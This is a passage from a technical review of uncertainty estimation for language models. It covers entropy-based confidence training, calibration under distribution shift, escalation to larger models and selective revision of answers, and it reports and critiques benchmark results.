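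2. Use Platt scaling on labelled questions to convert the entropy into $u_{\text{cal}}$, the probability that the answer is wrong.
3. Give the model the question and an answer it produced earlier. Have it reason about its uncertainty and state a probability $u$ that the answer is wrong.
4. Reward the model for stating a number close to the target:

$$R = 1 - \max(0.05,\; |u - u_{\text{cal}}|)$$

If the target is 0.30 and the model states a confidence of 0.50, the reward is 0.80. The reward reaches its maximum of 0.95 when the stated confidence is within 0.05 of the target. The training applies only to the confidence step, so it doesn't change the answers.

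Jenane and colleagues compared this with a reward based on the Brier score, which uses each answer's right-or-wrong label instead of entropy. They trained the models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, then tested them on new questions from both sets and on GSM8K.

| Method | Trivia and search questions: ECE, AUROC | GSM8K: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.420, 0.519 | 0.322, 0.538 |
| No training, with written reasoning | 0.342, 0.662 | 0.223, 0.622 |
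| Brier reward | 0.157, 0.834 | 0.333, 0.669 |
| Entropy reward | 0.072, 0.815 | 0.032, 0.667 |

Training on entropy gave much better calibration than training on labels, but slightly worse ranking. The calibration result may be due to noise in single labels, which count an answer with a 70% chance of being right as either entirely right or entirely wrong. But labels also contain information about consistent errors, whereas an entropy target teaches the model to be confident in them, which may explain the worse ranking. The table doesn't include the sampled entropy itself, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the trained model loses in exchange for using less compute.

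An earlier method puts the confidence in the same reply as the answer. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions, grouped equivalent answers and used isotonic regression to convert each group's share into a probability. They then trained the model to add one of five phrases to its answer, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". On MMLU, the confidence stated in a single reply from Llama 3.2 3B had an AUROC of 0.743, compared with 0.646 for semantic clustering of 20 samples. For Ministral 8B, the figures were 0.693 and 0.667.

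However, training also made the answers less accurate. Llama's accuracy was 53.2%, compared with 61.3% when the untrained model stated its confidence on request. Jenane and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the two steps separate. Hager and colleagues' method also takes a lot of computation because it samples two million answers per dataset, the same number as 20 samples for each of 100,000 user questions.

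### When the questions change

A calibration fitted on one set of questions can fail on another even if the ranking remains just as good. In Arana and colleagues' data, about 91% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones were unanimous. Suppose that these shares stay the same on a harder set, where the models get only half of the questions right. The probability that a unanimous answer is right is then

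$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.91}{0.5 \times 0.91 + 0.5 \times 0.40} \approx 0.69$$

The old calibration would still give these answers a probability of about 0.9. A system with a threshold of 0.8 would answer them, although it should decline. AUROC wouldn't reveal the problem, because it compares right answers with wrong ones and doesn't depend on how many there are of each.

This example is a *label shift*, in which the proportion of right answers changes but the spread within each group doesn't. A small labelled sample of the new questions can then be used to estimate the new accuracy and correct the calibration. In a *covariate shift*, the mix of questions changes, but the probability of a right answer to each kind of question stays the same. The usual remedy is to give more weight to old labelled examples that resemble the new questions, which works only if there are some. *When Accuracy Gaps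 Fail to Certify* (2026) treats these as separate assumptions to test. Both assumptions could fail for semantic entropy if the model has many misconceptions about the new subject, because more of its errors would then be unanimous.

It is hard to predict whether a calibration will transfer to new data. Ma and colleagues tested calibrations of token probabilities on five open models and three sets of mathematical word problems. Often, a calibration worked when moved from one set to another but not in the opposite direction. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, added increasing amounts of noise to the images in visual questions. Accuracy fell sharply, but average confidence, also based on token probabilities, hardly changed.

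Jenane and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Their entropy-trained model remained well calibrated on GSM8K, while the model trained with the Brier reward was about as badly calibrated there as the untrained one. But they tested only one model and one change of subject, and an AUROC of 0.667 means its confidence separated right answers from wrong only moderately well. It is safer to label some of the new questions. If 90 of 100 unanimous answers turn out to be right, the standard error is three percentage points, small enough to distinguish 90% accuracy from 69%.

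### Sending doubtful questions to a stronger model

A system can also *escalate* a doubtful question from a small model to a larger one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on both models. If the small model is right with probability $p_S$ and the large one with probability $p_L$, escalation pays only if

$$(p_L - p_S)(G + L) > c$$

where $c$ is the extra cost. A question that both models get wrong isn't worth escalating, however much the small model's samples disagree.

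Pishehvar and colleagues tested whether semantic entropy can guide the decision to escalate from Gemma-3 1B to Gemma-3 12B. They drew ten samples from the small model for each of 250 GSM8K problems. The small model's majority answer was right on 37.2% of the problems, and the large model's answer was right on 48.4%. At least one of the two was right on 57.2%, which is the highest accuracy any escalation rule could achieve.

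They compared semantic entropy with token confidence, the average log-probability of the tokens in one of the majority answers. They also included each problem's difficulty, measured by the number of calculations in the reference solution. The table gives AUROCs for predicting three outcomes.

| Signal | Small model is wrong | Escalation corrects the answer | Large model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
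| Semantic entropy | 0.871 | 0.734 | 0.639 |
| Token confidence | 0.647 | 0.648 | 0.490 |
| Both combined | 0.852 | 0.749 | 0.608 |
| Difficulty | 0.649 | 0.522 | 0.633 |

Semantic entropy was much better than token confidence at finding the small model's errors. It was less good at predicting whether escalation would help, because the small model's samples contain only indirect information about the large model. The samples may disagree as much on a problem the large model can solve as on one it can't.

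Escalating the 56% of problems with the highest entropy to the large model gave an accuracy of 52.8%, compared with 43.5% when the same number were escalated at random and 48.4% when the large model answered everything. Selective escalation can be more accurate than using the large model alone because it keeps some correct answers to problems that the large model would have got wrong.

However, with ten samples this used more compute than the large model alone. Pishehvar and colleagues assume, based on the number of parameters, that one large-model answer takes as much compute as 12 small-model answers. The average per problem is then $10 + 0.56 \times 12 \approx 16.7$ units, compared with 12 for the large model alone. With five samples, the average fell to 11.6 units and accuracy was 52.0%. In the same experiment, the AUROC for finding the small model's errors was 0.791 with three samples,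 0.865 with five and 0.862 with ten. Five samples were therefore enough, although the saving of 0.4 units is small and could disappear under a different compute ratio.

The accuracies are surprisingly low. PaLM-540B got 56.5% on GSM8K with greedy decoding in 2022, more than Gemma-3 12B did here. The study limited answers to 256 tokens, which may have cut off some solutions. A solution that stops early leaves an arbitrary number as its final answer, an error that is easy to detect with entropy. Entropy's advantage over token confidence may therefore be smaller when models have enough tokens to finish.

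The study also describes several mistakes that can make an escalation signal look better than it is:

- Researchers may forget to compare the signal with the difficulty of the question. On a synthetic arithmetic test, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs. A simple rule that counted digits and operations got 0.839 and 0.830 without running a model.
- They may report how well the signal finds errors as if it were how well it predicts the benefit of escalation. On GSM8K, these AUROCs differ by 0.14.
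- The test may leave no room for improvement. Even a perfect escalation rule would have beaten the large model by only 2.1 points on the arithmetic test. In a pilot with PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and things, both models were wrong 72% of the time, and the small model was never right when the large one was wrong.
- The cost calculation may count all the samples as one unit, which hides the main expense.
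- A shortcut may work only because of how the test was built. Pishehvar and colleagues tried to predict the large model's success from its past results on similar questions. The AUROC was 0.908 on the arithmetic test, where similar questions were almost always equally difficult, but only 0.518 on GSM8K.

Small tests can also mislead. In a pilot with 15 arithmetic questions, token confidence had an AUROC of 0.857 for detecting the small model's errors. With 96 questions it was 0.43, slightly worse than chance. Drawing new samples for the same 96 questions changed the AUROC of semantic entropy by 0.04, so smaller differences in tests of this size could come from sampling alone.

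### Revising only the disputed answers

Disagreement can also determine which answers to revise. *CoRefine* (2026) describes a system that uses confidence to control how much refinement an answer gets. Revising selectively can help because, by the break-even formula, the repair rate must exceed nine times the damage rate when 90% of the initial answers are right, but only 0.67 times the damage rate when 40% are.

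Suppose a model's samples agree on 800 of 1,000 questions and disagree on the other 200. Its majority answers are right 90% of the time in the first group and 40% in the second, so 800 of the 1,000 answers are right. A critic corrects 20% of the wrong answers and makes 10% of the right ones wrong.

| Questions revised | Errors repaired | Right answers damaged | Right answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
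| None | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| All 1,000 | 40 | 80 | 760 |
| The 200 disputed ones | 24 | 8 | 816 |

Using the critic to revise every answer makes the results worse, but using it only where the sampled answers disagree improves them. This also cuts the critic's work to a fifth, although generating the samples needed to find those disagreements takes additional computation.

This example assumes that the critic performs equally well on disputed questions. It may do worse there, because these questions are probably harder and the model's right answers to them easier to overturn. If the repair rate on them were 10% and the damage rate 20%, revision would repair 12 answers and damage 16. But the critic may also repair few of the unanimous errors, since they are more likely to reflect misconceptions it shares. If so, leaving the unanimous answers alone would forgo even fewer repairs. Anyone who uses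 selective revision should therefore measure both rates on the disputed questions.

The first answers also have to remain good, because selective revision leaves most of them unchanged. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, points out that training can weaken first answers if it rewards only the final one. Getting the first answer right then raises the expected reward by only $1 - f - b$, where $f$ is the repair rate and $b$ is the damage rate, so the incentive to avoid errors shrinks as the model gets better at repairing them. With $f = 0.2$ and $b = 0.05$, the increase is 0.75.

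Arana and colleagues tested a form of selective repair in which the model answered again from scratch, without any critique, after being told to reason step by step. The new answer replaced the majority answer.

| Policy | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never repair | 80.6% | not reported |
| Repair the same number of answers at random | modest gain | similar to selective repair |
| Repair only when the samples disagree | 92.3% | 737,865 |
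| Always repair | 100.0% | 951,624 |

Selective repair used 22.5% fewer tokens than repairing everything and helped much more than random repair. But the accuracies are hard to believe. Selective repair's 92.3% accuracy is 480 right answers out of 520, which equals the 419 that were right before plus all 61 errors on which the samples disagreed. With universal repair, every answer was right. These results imply that a step-by-step prompt corrected every error it was applied to and never made a right answer wrong, even though GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku had got only 60% and 64% of the multiple-choice questions right. The totals would be the same if the evaluation had counted every repaired answer as correct. Arana and colleagues attribute the perfect score partly to tasks on which the models already did very well, but that doesn't explain the multiple-choice results.

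They also acknowledge that the gains may come from step-by-step reasoning rather than from the choice of questions. The token counts make this a serious objection. The difference between the last two policies implies that each repair took about 510 tokens, so the initial samples account for about 93% of the tokens used by selective repair. Asking for step-by-step reasoning once per question, without the initial samples, would have taken about 264,000 tokens in total. If the accuracies were right, this would be more accurate than selective repair and use fewer tokens. The experiment therefore provides little evidence for using disagreement to choose which answers to revise, and the case for doing so still rests mainly on the break-even formula.

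### Confidence after critique

Critique can change a model's confidence as well as its answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had two small models revise their answers to MMLU questions over several rounds, and measured the models' confidence from token probabilities. With simple prompts, Llama 2 7B Chat became less accurate and its calibration error rose. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, became more accurate after an initial dip, but it was badly calibrated throughout. For both models, high-confidence answers were right less often in the fifth round than in the first.

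The study reports calibration error but not AUROC, so it doesn't show whether confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones or was merely too high overall, which rescaling could fix. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes these possibilities for a different procedure, in which a model trains repeatedly on its own outputs. During training, confidence kept rising while accuracy and AUROC changed little. Choosing the training data by the model's own confidence made the overconfidence worse, although only one run tested this.

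Later tests suggest that critique doesn't always increase confidence. In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) had four models critique both their answers and their stated confidence for five rounds, with all earlier rounds in the prompt. Accuracy didn't improve noticeably. Llama became less confident over the rounds and Qwen more confident, while the confidence of two reasoning models mostly stayed the same. On average, calibration and ranking improved slightly in mathematics but got worse on factual questions.

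The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on factual comparisons (ComparisonQA), yes-or-no questions that require several facts (StrategyQA) and altered mathematics problems (MATH-Perturb). The last column shows the effect of training the model to critique its stated confidence. GPT-4o wrote the example critiques after comparing the model's reasoning on 2,000 questions with reference solutions.

| Questions | Original: accuracy, ECE, AUROC | Self-critique: accuracy, ECE, AUROC | Training on critiques: accuracy, ECE, AUROC |
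|---|---|---|---|
| ComparisonQA | 69.7%, 0.195, 0.628 | 68.4%, 0.238, 0.630 | 70.0%, 0.194, 0.630 |
| StrategyQA | 65.1%, 0.226, 0.612 | 62.9%, 0.238, 0.603 | 69.0%, 0.179, 0.644 |
| MATH-Perturb | 37.8%, 0.609, 0.571 | 37.4%, 0.610, 0.578 | 40.0%, 0.588, 0.593 |

Self-critique mostly made calibration worse and hardly changed the ranking. Training helped on StrategyQA, but the model remained extremely overconfident in mathematics. Zong and colleagues also report that a trained reasoning model was better calibrated than GPT-4o on MATH-Perturb. However, using that model's stated uncertainty about the question to identify errors was still worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.457.

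If a system revises its answers, it should probably calibrate its confidence after the last round, because the probability should describe the answer that the user receives. Huang and colleagues tried calibrating before the first round, after every round and once at the end. Calibrating once at the end gave by far the lowest error in their detailed results, but their abstract recommends calibrating after every round, so the study is weak support for either approach.

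The spread of the samples, by contrast, is most informative before any critique. Suppose ten independent answers split six to four, and the model then reads them all and writes ten revised answers that agree. The entropy falls from 0.67 nats to zero, but, as in a debate among copies, the agreement may only mean that all ten followed the majority. A calibration fitted on independent samples would give the agreed answer a high probability of being right. A system that uses both methods should therefore store the original entropy and use labelled examples to learn how often revised answers are right at each level of that entropy.
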